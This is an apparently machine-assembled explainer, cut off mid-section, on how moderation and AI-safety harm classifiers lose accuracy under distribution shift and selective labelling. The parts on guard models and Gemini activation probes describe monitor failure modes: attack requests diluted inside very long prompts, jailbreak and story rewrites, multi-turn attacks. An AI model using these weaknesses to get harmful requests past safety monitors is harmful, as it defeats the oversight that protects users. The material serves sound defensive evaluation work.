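# Robustness of Harm Classifiers Trained on Logged Labels Under Distribution Shift

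## What is a harm classifier, and what does it mean for its data to shift?

A harm classifier is a machine-learning model that scores content for violations of a safety policy. Social networks run these models on posts, images and videos, and AI companies run them on users' prompts to a language model and on the model's replies. The score is usually a number between 0 and 1 for each type of harm, and a rule turns it into an action. Many harm classifiers are trained on logged labels, which are stored decisions that human reviewers made during normal operation. These labels cost little extra because the company needs the decisions anyway, and millions of them accumulate. But they cover only the content that reviewers happened to judge, under the policy in force at the time, and the classifier is later used on other content. Distribution shift is a difference between training and use in the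 joint distribution of content and true labels.

### From a post to a stored label

A picture of a bloody body probably breaks a social network's rules, but it may be acceptable if it shows a birth. Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues (2020) give this example in *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks*, a survey written at Facebook.

A classifier scores the photograph when it is uploaded. If the score indicates a violation with very high confidence, the system may remove the photograph before anyone has looked at it. A less certain score sends it to a reviewer, and the network may show it to fewer people in the meantime. A low score leaves it up, though users can still report it, which also sends it to a reviewer. The classifier only makes predictions. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works*, a separate system decides whether to delete content, demote it or send it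 to human review. That second system can be very simple. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) describes how, on the social network Bluesky, a commercial image classifier returns scores for 128 classes and a rule engine applies hard-coded thresholds to produce labels such as "nudity".

*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes the review stage at Facebook at the time. Every user report or classifier flag created a job, which joined a queue of similar jobs, grouped for instance by language and suspected violation. A reviewer then marked the content as benign, passed it to a colleague or took action against it. Meta orders this work by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the content is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. The person who posted the photograph can appeal. Meta also uses every reviewer decision to train its technology, so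 the score that helped to pick the photograph for review has also helped to produce a training example for the next classifier. A post that nobody reviews gets no label, a problem researchers call selective labels.

Some labels are produced separately from enforcement. Makhijani and colleagues note that Facebook divided its reviewers' time between enforcing policy and labelling content for training. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar operation at TikTok. Annotators judge videos against written guidelines, and their labels train the small models that run live on the platform. For a clear-cut issue such as clickbait, one annotator decides and quality staff re-check a random sample. For a more subjective issue such as sexually suggestive content, two annotators judge each video separately, and a third settles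 any disagreement.

Large models have started to take over part of this job. At TikTok, they label the videos on which their confidence is high and leave the rest to people, which cut human labour by 27% to 85% on the three issues for which Chen and colleagues give figures. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI already did half of Meta's content review in June 2026. Meta employees complained in November that the AI systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, while the company said that its newest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Because of this automation, a growing share of the labels that platforms store no longer records a human judgement.

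### The same path for a prompt

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help with a story in which a character plans an attack. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers, built from versions of the company's Claude model, that check traffic in real time. If a classifier detects a likely violation, the system can add instructions that steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. The company may also warn the user or close the account.

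A review process much like a social network's sits behind this. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists automated detection, user reports, human review of flagged content, enforcement and appeal. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that the company's reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and at patterns of behaviour over time, because automated systems can detect a worrying signal without capturing the intent behind it. A reviewer may therefore clear or escalate the story about the attack for reasons that do not appear in the prompt.

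The decision can feed back into training here too. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company may use flagged conversations from its consumer products to train its Safeguards team's models. Unflagged conversations are harder to learn from than unflagged posts, because other people may see and report a public post but have no access to a private chat. By default, Anthropic employees cannot read retained conversations from certain business customers of its most capable models. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* allows human review only through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and the company deletes most of the data after 30 days.

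Other developers sell or give away classifiers for this purpose. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) presents one that scores logged conversations on 14 categories of harm, so that a team can send the highest-scoring ones to its reviewers.

### What the training data contain

Let X be the content as the classifier receives it, meaning the words or pixels plus any metadata. Let Y be the true label, which is 1 if a careful reviewer with all the relevant context would judge that the content breaks the current policy, and 0 otherwise. Let S be 1 if the item went to review and 0 otherwise. Since Y can depend on context outside X, as with the photograph of the birth, even a perfect classifier may only be able to give the probability that Y is 1.

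The recorded label in the database can differ from Y. Chen and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.73 for purely manual labels of sexually suggestive videos. (F1 combines missed violations and false alarms in one number, and 1 is perfect.) Labels from models also contain errors. Ovalle and colleagues had a jury of language models label part of their training data, and the jury agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. Agreement was much lower in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), where the language model Haiku labelled about 1.25 million comments from news sites. Haiku flagged 65% of the comments whose human reference label was toxic and 19% of the others. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.25.

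The classifier learns from the content and recorded labels of items with S = 1, but its operator needs good predictions of Y for all items, reviewed or not, both today and next month. The choice of what to review, reviewers' errors, confounders (hidden causes that affect both a feature of the content and its label) and changes over time can all create a gap between what the classifier learns and what the operator needs.

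Ordinary training does nothing about any of these. Its formal name is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. A loss function ℓ assigns a penalty for the gap between the classifier's output f(xᵢ) on example i and the recorded label yᵢ, and training searches for the f that makes the average penalty over all n examples as small as possible:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

If the training examples are independent draws from a single distribution, and there are enough of them given the model's flexibility, a low average loss on the training set implies a low expected loss on new draws from that distribution. It does not guarantee a low loss on draws from a different one. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) observe in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that developers of autonomous systems often assume training and run-time data share one distribution. When the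 distribution shifts, developers can no longer rely on the assumptions they built the model on.

Suppose posts in some dialect make up 1% of the training data and 30% of later traffic. A classifier that gets all of them wrong and everything else right has an error rate of 1% in training and 30% in use. If the training data had contained no posts in the dialect, the classifier's training error would have been zero, and so would the training error of a classifier that also got the dialect right. Many classifiers trained by ERM do well on new data, but training error doesn't show whether a given one will.

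### Covariate, label and concept shift

González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, sort the ways in which data can move by splitting the joint distribution of content and label into factors. There are two equivalent ways to do it:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

Here P(X) is the mix of content, and P(Y | X) is the chance that a given item is harmful. P(Y) is the share of content that is harmful, and P(X | Y) describes what harmful and harmless content each look like.

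Under **covariate shift**, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, when an election campaign begins, political posts may go from a small share of traffic to a large one, while any particular post is as likely to break the rules as it was before. If a classifier had learned the right probability for every kind of post, its probabilities would still be right after the shift. Real classifiers can become less accurate because their estimates are poor for kinds of posts that had few training examples, and the shift can make those posts more common.

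Under **label shift**, which González and colleagues call prior probability shift, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) stays the same. For example, a fraud ring might start posting ten times as many scams of a familiar type. Scams and ordinary posts each look the same as before, but scams make up a larger share of the total. González and colleagues point out that this also changes P(Y | X). An ambiguous message such as "limited offer, write to me" is now more likely to be a scam, even though the definition of a scam hasn't changed.

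Under **concept shift**, P(Y | X) changes, so the same content now deserves a different label. Halevy and colleagues describe how, when posts about bogus treatments appeared during the COVID-19 pandemic, Facebook updated its guidance to tell reviewers that its policy of removing content leading to imminent physical harm covered these posts. If reviewers had previously let such a post stand, its logged label would now be wrong. Chen and colleagues report that TikTok often updates its annotation guidelines every month. Moving a classifier between organisations also causes concept shift, since each has its own policy. Ovalle and colleagues compared ten public safety benchmark sets with the policy behind their classifier, and two language-model judges agreed that about 16% of the original labels conflicted with that policy.

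A policy change can make old labels wrong, and they stay wrong until someone revises them. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system in which moderators audit samples of logged cases against the current policy and revise the affected labels. Some step like this seems unavoidable. González and colleagues argue that no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the relation between content and label, so the model has to receive new information, possibly as new labelled examples.

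It would help to know which shift has occurred, but a platform may be unable to tell from its data, because after deployment it has plenty of new content and few or no new labels. If posts resembling scams become more common, there may be more scams, or a legitimate type of sales post that always resembled a scam may have become popular. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) concludes that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot separate label shift from covariate shift. The shift also need not be purely one or the other. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes criticism that the two assumptions, taken on their own, are insufficient for common tasks, and it studies a broader family that includes both. A mixture is to be expected in moderation, since an election can bring new topics, more abuse and an emergency change of policy in the same week.

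### Precision, recall and rare harms

An operator turns scores into decisions by setting a threshold and flagging everything above it. **Recall** is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless items that it flags. **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, so a recall figure means little without a measure of false alarms. For example, Chen and colleagues report the recall of TikTok's live models at the threshold where precision is 50%. Recall was 57.4% for clickbait and 30.5% for sexually suggestive content.

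Recall and the false positive rate each concern one class at a time, so pure label shift leaves both unchanged at a fixed threshold. Precision mixes the classes and depends on prevalence, the share of content that is harmful. With prevalence p,

precision = recall × p / (recall × p + false positive rate × (1 − p))

Consider a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and give it 100,000 items:

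| Prevalence | Harmful items | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 90.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |

The classifier is the same in every row, but the share of its flags that are mistakes rises from about one in eleven at 10% prevalence to about eleven in twelve at 0.1%. To restore 91% precision at the lower prevalence without losing recall, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate from 1% to about 0.009%.

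These prevalences are realistic. Chen and colleagues report that TikTok's training sets contain roughly 10% violations and that its evaluation sets are close to balanced. Makhijani and colleagues report that hate speech accounted for 0.10% to 0.11% of content views on Facebook in the third quarter of 2020. This figure counts views rather than posts, but only the order of magnitude matters here. Precision measured on a balanced test set can therefore be almost useless for predicting how much of reviewers' time will go to false positives. Ovalle and colleagues report that their classifier catches 78.6% of harmful requests when it is allowed to flag 5% of safe ones. If 0.1% of requests were harmful, that false positive rate would keep precision below 2% even with perfect recall. Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to choose the threshold on a labelled sample of their own conversations, since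 false positive rates in production may differ from those on the benchmark.

Label shift also changes what a score means. Suppose scores match real frequencies when 10% of content is harmful, so half of the posts with a score of 0.5 break the rules. If prevalence falls to 0.1% and nothing else changes, fewer than 1% of the posts with that score break the rules, but a hard-coded threshold still treats them the same way.

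To compare classifiers without fixing a threshold, researchers often plot precision against recall at every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve, or AUPRC. It suits rare harms because many false alarms lower it, however large the pool of harmless content. But like precision, it depends on prevalence. A classifier that ranks items at random has an AUPRC of about 0.1 when 10% of items are harmful and about 0.001 when 0.1% are. AUPRC can therefore be lower on one dataset than another just because prevalence is lower, even if the classifier is equally good at telling harmful content from harmless.

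## How much accuracy is lost, and do classifiers built on language models lose less?

How much accuracy a harm classifier loses depends mostly on what has changed. Over five years of Reddit posts, one strong language model kept finding about the same share of hate speech. But a guard model, which is a language model trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, can become almost useless when its input changes from chat messages to the record of an AI agent's actions. Large general-purpose models tend to lose less accuracy than small specialised ones, but they cost far more to run and have their own weaknesses.

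### Newer posts and newer words

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 models could identify hateful Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 without further training. It therefore measures how well a fixed model classifies each year's posts, not how quickly a classifier trained on one company's logs would lose accuracy.

GPT-4o had the best average score, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. The F1 of mT0-large, an open model, fell from 0.50 to 0.38. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models rely too much on older meanings. For example, a model may interpret "gammon" as ham even though the word has become a political insult.

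Much of this fall comes from lower prevalence, which reduces precision and therefore F1. The published scores make it possible to estimate how much rarer hate became in the sample. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, scored exactly zero on hateful posts in every year, which suggests that it called nearly everything non-hateful. The F1 of such a model on non-hateful posts is 2q/(1 + q), where q is the share of posts that are non-hateful. This score rose from 0.67 to 0.83, so the hateful share must have fallen from about 50% to about 29%. Given the prevalence, a model's two F1 scores determine its recall and false positive rate:

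| Model | Recall, 2017 | Recall, 2022 | False positive rate, 2017 | False positive rate, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 81% | 31% | 36% |
| mT0-large | 49% | 49% | 44% | 44% |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 74% | 66% | 23% | 30% |

By these estimates, mT0-large did not get worse, GPT-4o got slightly worse on harmless posts only, and FLAN-T5-xl got worse on both harmful and harmless posts. An operator would still see lower precision from all three models, but teaching mT0-large new vocabulary would not have prevented its drop.

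A second experiment in the same study tests the effect of new vocabulary alone. It paired each of 341 sentences with a version in which a newly coined term, such as "doomscrolling", replaced a word without changing the meaning, so the correct label should stay the same. Six of the 20 models changed their answer more than 10% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 9.4% of the time. The Perspective API, a dedicated toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, changed its answer only 2.9% of the time and had the highest F1. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. FLAN-Alpaca-xl changed 14.1% of its answers, while a smaller version changed 4.0%.

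Classifiers trained on posts from a particular period seem to lose more accuracy. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Florio and colleagues in which hate speech models lost more than 10–15% of their macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) on posts far in time from the training data. Part of the difficulty is that words such as "snowflake" gain a hostile sense but keep their harmless one, so adding them to a list of banned words would cause many false positives.

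Standard benchmarks give little help in choosing a model that will stay accurate over time. Di Bonaventura and colleagues ranked their models on four fixed hate speech benchmarks and compared each ranking with the one from the year-by-year test. The rank correlations ranged from −0.15 to −0.28. All four 90% confidence intervals include zero, so the study doesn't show that good benchmark scores predict bad performance over time, but it does make a strong positive relation unlikely.

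### From chat messages to agents and unfamiliar policies

*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on three benchmarks: ATBench, PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench. ATBench contains agent traces. An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line, and its trace is the record of its messages, tool calls and results. In PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, the guard model must apply a policy that comes with the input. The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

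| Model | ATBench (agent traces) | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 8.3 | 8.0 | 70.4 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| AgentDoG-4B | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |
| UniGuard-0.6B | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

The smaller Qwen3Guard model scored between 65.5 and 86.0 on eight tests with ordinary prompts and responses, and 9.8 on the traces. The benchmarks may differ in prevalence, so this drop doesn't measure the loss exactly. But prevalence can't be the main explanation, because GPT-5.2 scored 66.5 on the same traces.

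Every model in the table is a language model, so building a classifier on one does not by itself prevent a loss of accuracy. Making the guard model bigger does not help much either, since the 4B version of Qwen3Guard has nearly seven times as many parameters as the smaller version and does no better on traces. PolicyGuard-4B is the best model on the benchmark it was designed for and the worst on traces. GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, does reasonably well on all three benchmarks.

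Pham and colleagues then tried to improve the smaller Qwen3Guard with better data. They took 1,000 public safety cases and wrote each in several forms, including a prompt, a response, a conversation, an agent trace and a multi-agent trace. One part of the training objective makes the model's internal representations of the same case more similar across forms. Another penalises confidence on one version of a case when the model does badly on the others. The resulting model, UniGuard-0.6B, has an average F1 of 68.7 on the three benchmarks, up from 23.6. Its F1 on ordinary prompts and responses fell by only 0.35 points on average.

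Most of the improvement came from the data. Fine-tuning on the same cases without the two extra objectives raised the average to 55.7, which accounts for 32 of the 45 points gained. But the extra objectives had a large effect on confidence. On agent traces, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 49 points for the original model and 8 for UniGuard. If a platform sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers, they won't see the errors a guard model makes with high confidence. A language model wrote the training traces, and Pham and colleagues do not claim that the method carries over to new kinds of harm or new tools.

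### When harm becomes rarer

A change in prevalence alone can make a different classifier the best choice. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested general-purpose and guard models on about 1,400 items from seven public safety benchmarks, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. If π is the prevalence of harm and a miss costs λ times as much as a false positive, the average cost per item is

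R = (1 − π) × false positive rate + π × λ × miss rate

OLMo-2-7B flagged 9.8% of harmless items and missed 54.1% of harmful ones. Qwen2.5-32B flagged 18.6% and missed 8.7%. If half of all content is harmful and both kinds of error count equally, the overall error rate is 32% for OLMo and 14% for Qwen. If only 1% is harmful, the rates are 10% for OLMo and 19% for Qwen. Hu therefore finds OLMo preferable when at most 5% of content is harmful, and Qwen in most other conditions. Gemma-2-9B, which misses the least harmful content of the three, is preferable only when harm is common and missing it is weighted heavily.

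OLMo's advantage comes from answering "safe" most of the time. A system that flags nothing always answers "safe", and its expected loss is π × λ, or 0.01 in the example with 1% prevalence. Flagging becomes worthwhile as misses become more serious relative to false positives, but with these error rates Qwen overtakes OLMo before OLMo beats flagging nothing, so OLMo never has the lowest expected loss of the three options at any prevalence. At 0.1% prevalence, a miss would have to be about 200 times as bad as a false positive before Qwen beat flagging nothing. These calculations use each model's yes-or-no answers, and an operator who can raise the threshold has better options.

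In Hu's comparison of model types, all four guard models flagged a smaller share of harmless items than the 33% average for general-purpose models. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's own policy covers only four types of harm, so some of its misses reflect a difference in policy rather than an inability to recognise the content.

### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

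An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal states. The model computes these states anyway when it processes a prompt, so a probe adds very little computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes cost over 10,000 times less than asking a language model to classify each prompt, and the findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind has deployed on Gemini.

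The researchers trained on some kinds of data and held others back for the test:

| Kind of data | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: short everyday prompts | yes | yes | yes |
| Harmless: short security questions that resemble attacks | yes | no | yes |
| Harmless: security conversations over several turns | yes | no | yes |
| Harmless: very long coding prompts | no | no | yes |
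| Harmful: short attack requests | yes | yes | yes |
| Harmful: conversations that turn into attacks | yes | no | yes |
| Harmful: attack requests inside very long prompts | no | no | yes |
| Harmful: attack requests altered with known jailbreaks | no | no | yes |
| Harmful: attack requests rewritten as stories by a language model | no | no | yes |

A jailbreak is a change of wording meant to get past a model's safeguards. No prompt appears in more than one column, and the test data differ from the training and validation data even for the types of prompt marked "yes" in all three columns. For everyday prompts, the training data came from one Google product and the validation and test data from another. These test prompts were all about coding, and none of the validation prompts were. The very long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The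 researchers made the long harmful prompts by placing an attack request before, after or inside a large amount of ordinary code.

The simplest probe gives each token a score and takes the average:

score = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the model's internal state at token j, w is a list of learned weights, and n is the number of tokens. Suppose an attack request has 100 tokens that score +4 each, and the probe flags any input with an average score above 0. On its own, the request averages +4, so the probe flags it. If 900,000 tokens of harmless code surround it and score −1 each, the average is almost exactly −1, and the probe misses the attack.

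An attention probe uses a weighted average, in which tokens that look important count for more. Even if each token of the request has 1,000 times the weight of a token of code, the request makes up only a tenth of the total weight, and the score is −0.5.

Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe replaces the average with a maximum. The probe has several "heads", each of which scores every token in its own way. It adds up each head's highest score, so harmless text around an attack can't dilute the result. But a longer prompt gives the probe more chances to make a mistake. If one harmless token in a million got a high score at random, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would contain at least one about 59% of the time.

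As a compromise, the rolling-window probe calculates a weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest. An isolated high score tends to be averaged out, but an attack request is usually long enough to fill a window. The table shows the performance of these designs and of two Gemini models that Kramár and colleagues prompted to act as classifiers.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
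|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, simple average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, switched to MultiMax after training | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Probe trained with MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
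| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% | 27.4% | 41.8% |

The rolling-window probe handles prompts far longer than any in its training data. Training an attention probe on long prompts works about as well but is 22 times as expensive. A search with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, also supports the new designs. It tried about 2,500 probe designs, and the two that Kramár and colleagues selected for comparison both resemble MultiMax.

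Even with its better design, the rolling-window probe still misses about a quarter of multi-turn attacks and over 40% of rewritten ones. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable architecture and diverse training data. Flash misses about half as many multi-turn and rewritten attacks as the probe, so the larger model does lose less accuracy on these. But Flash Lite, also a general-purpose language model, misses more than half of the attacks in long prompts.

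The researchers also combined the two types of classifier in a cascade. The probe scores every prompt, and the system uses the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high. It sends the prompts in between to a language model. When about 8% of prompts went to Flash, the cascade had a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade could also have a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The saving is clear, but the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the improvement in accuracy is uncertain.

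That overall error gives a false positive on everyday prompts ten times the weight of a missed attack, because almost all real traffic is harmless. The rolling-window probe's error is therefore 2.6% and Flash's is 2.0%, even though they differ greatly in how many attacks they miss. A different weighting could favour a different cascade. No cascade can correct a probe's high-confidence errors. If a shift pushes the scores of attacks far below the lower threshold, as averaging does in long prompts, the cascade does not send them to the language model. Attackers who adapt to a classifier remain a separate problem, and Kramár and colleagues found that their own techniques did little to stop such attackers.

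### A probe that learned from a language model's labels

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built at the company Reflection AI and trained directly on long agent traces. The probe keeps a running memory, so each score reflects earlier messages as well as the current token. The training data contained over a million labelled chunks, each a single request, action or explanation.

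The probe's threshold was set to flag at most 5% of harmless traces in the validation data. On the test data, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model with a threshold set in the same way. The probe's advantage was mostly in locating harm within a trace, since it caught 94.1% of traces containing any harm and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%. The probe also flagged 10.8% of harmless chunks, compared with 7.2% for Kimi K3.

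A language model judged each chunk by answering a series of questions about the policy. If its answers were too uncertain to settle the verdict, Alfano and colleagues left the chunk unlabeled and excluded it from both the training loss and the evaluation. These chunks are probably among the hardest, and a deployed probe has to score them too, so its accuracy on all traffic is likely to be lower than 93.1%.

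The judge also seems to have made mistakes. Within harmful traces, the probe flagged 21% of the chunks that the judge had labelled harmless. Many of these appeared harmful when the researchers read them, so some of the probe's apparent false positives may be correct. However, the same judge labelled both the probe's training data and the test data. This may give the probe an advantage over Kimi K3, which was given only a written policy.

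The probe also caught a smaller share of harmful traces from real deployments than from the researchers' synthetic campaign. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless validation traces, it caught 72.7% of the harmful deployment traces and 92.1% of the synthetic ones. At the 5% setting, it caught 92.5% and 97.8%. Deployment data made up more than half of the training conversations, so a lack of deployment examples doesn't obviously explain the gap.

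On data from outside the project, general-purpose language models produced fewer false positives than the probe. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions at the 5% setting, while three language models flagged between 0% and 0.09%, although they judged whole sessions and had their own thresholds. On single requests from the CyberSecEval benchmark, all three separated harmful from harmless requests better than the probe did at false positive rates below 10%. A probe trained on agent traces may therefore be the best tool for agent traces but not for short questions.

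### Memorised answers, or the wrong test?

Sometimes a score falls because the earlier score was too high. If a classifier's training data included benchmark items or close copies of them, which researchers call contamination, the classifier may have memorised the answers.

*GuardNet* (Neves, da Cruz Filho et al., 2026) reports what looks like an extreme case. The detector protectai-v2 scored a perfect F1 of 1.000 on the paper's own set of 50 prompts, which a language model wrote and which may have reproduced publicly known attacks. On 200 items from another benchmark, JBB-Behaviors, its F1 was 0.000. Neves and colleagues interpret this as evidence of memorisation and a complete failure to generalise.

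But the detector's developer built it for a different task. According to Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, it detects prompt injection in English and "does not detect jailbreak attacks". Prompt injection means inserting instructions that make a model act against its operator's wishes. A plain request for something harmful need not contain such instructions, so the detector could let it through even when working as intended.

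The F1 of zero is also less informative than it seems, because it must come from a fixed threshold. Neves and colleagues present it as the best F1 across all thresholds, but about half of the benchmark's items are harmful, so flagging everything would give an F1 of about 0.67. The detector ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one 60% of the time, a little better than chance.

Memorisation may still have contributed to the perfect score, because the 50 prompts included jailbreaks and the detector's training data included a public collection of jailbreaks. Protect AI gives a more useful comparison for the detector's intended task. The detector's accuracy was 99.93% on the original evaluation data and 95.25% on 20,000 prompts from datasets that it had not trained on. Recall hardly changed, but precision fell from 99.9% to 91.6%, so most of the additional errors were false positives.

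In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on 1,300 public prompts to 33.8% on 145 new ones. The paper suggests overfitting to public benchmarks and possible contamination. However, the public prompts were openly harmful, while the new ones hid the harm behind a professional context. The model may have memorised the public prompts, or it may find disguised requests harder. Separating these explanations would require new prompts that are openly harmful.

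### When the classifier changes and the content does not

The Perspective API shows how a shift can happen in the tool used to measure toxicity. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 as a free service that gives a comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Newspapers used it to moderate comments, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. It also became a standard research tool. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) identifies 241 papers that use or study it. Some used it to remove toxic text from language models' training data, and others to measure how toxic the resulting models were.

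Jigsaw retrained the model behind the Perspective API from time to time, which made sense because slurs and coded language change. But users could not stay on an older version, and Jigsaw did not publish a full record of the changes, so two papers could report Perspective API scores that came from different classifiers.

Pozzobon and colleagues (2023), as described by Hartmann and colleagues, measured the effect by using a later version of the API to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a fixed set of prompts for testing whether language models produce toxic text. Although the text was identical, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on the toxicity test in HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks. A researcher who compared a new model's score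 with an older published one could have mistaken an update to the API for progress in safety. Classifiers built on hosted language models carry the same risk if the provider can replace the model without changing its name.

Rescoring old and new outputs with the same version of Perspective would fix such a comparison, but this will soon be impossible. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the API's last day. Researchers can still study the Perspective scores that Hartmann and colleagues released for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but they won't be able to get comparable scores for new text.

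## How does the choice of what gets reviewed bias the labels?

A classifier trained on logged labels faces a distribution shift from its first day of use, because reviewers see only a small and unrepresentative part of what people post. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for the second quarter of 2023: 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. An earlier classifier and users' reports largely decide which posts reach a reviewer. This causes selection bias, because the labelled posts are not a random sample of all posts.

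How much the labels are biased depends on how posts were chosen for review. If the choice depended only on information available to the classifier, such as the words of a post, the log shows the right rate of harm for each kind of post but contains the kinds in the wrong proportions. If the choice depended on information unavailable to the classifier, the rates are wrong too. If some kinds of post had no chance of review, the log contains no information about them.

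### From bail hearings to review queues

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave the problem its name and uses bail as one example. A court finds out whether defendants will return for trial only if the judge releases them, and judges try to release the people who will return. The defendants with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample. Judges may also rely on information missing from the court's data, so a released defendant and a jailed one who look identical in the data may have been quite different.

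*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a company that made small loans. If a model rejected an applicant whom a loan officer had approved, the company could check whether that person had repaid. It could not check the model's approval of an applicant whom the officer had rejected, because no loan had been made.

If a new moderation classifier would not flag a post that the old one sent to review, a human label shows which was right. If the new classifier would flag a post that the old one did not, and no user reported it, there is no label. A platform can therefore check fairly easily whether a new classifier raises fewer false alarms than the old one, but it can't easily check whether the new one catches harm that the old one missed, which may be the reason for building it.

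Meta says its reviewers used to spend the vast majority of their time on user reports, and that many of the resulting decisions did little to improve its technology. Meta's *How technology detects violations* says that, in most categories, its technology now finds over 90% of violating content before anyone reports it. That percentage covers only content Meta acted on, so it leaves out harmful posts that neither the technology nor a user noticed.

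Posts that a classifier scores as clearly harmful may also go unreviewed, because the system may remove them automatically. Lykouris and Weng describe the usual arrangement as two thresholds, with human review only for posts that score between them. Human labels are therefore most plentiful for borderline posts. A post that the system removes automatically gets a human label only if something such as an appeal prompts a second look.

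### The right rates in the wrong proportions

Suppose first that review depends only on X, the content as the classifier receives it. The propensity, meaning the probability that the company selects an item for labelling, then differs between kinds of post. But within each kind, harmful and harmless posts have the same chance of review, so

P(Y | X, S = 1) = P(Y | X)

where S = 1 means that a post went to review. The table shows an invented platform with 100,000 posts. Some contain an insult from the company's list, others contain a coded phrase that is sometimes hateful, and most contain neither.

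| Kind of post | Posts | Harmful | Review rate | Reviewed | Reviewed and harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed insult | 2,000 | 1,000 (50%) | 90% | 1,800 | 900 |
| Coded phrase | 8,000 | 800 (10%) | 5% | 400 | 40 |
| Neither | 90,000 | 90 (0.1%) | 0.1% | 90 | about 0 |
| All posts | 100,000 | 1,890 (1.9%) | 2.3% | 2,290 | 940 |

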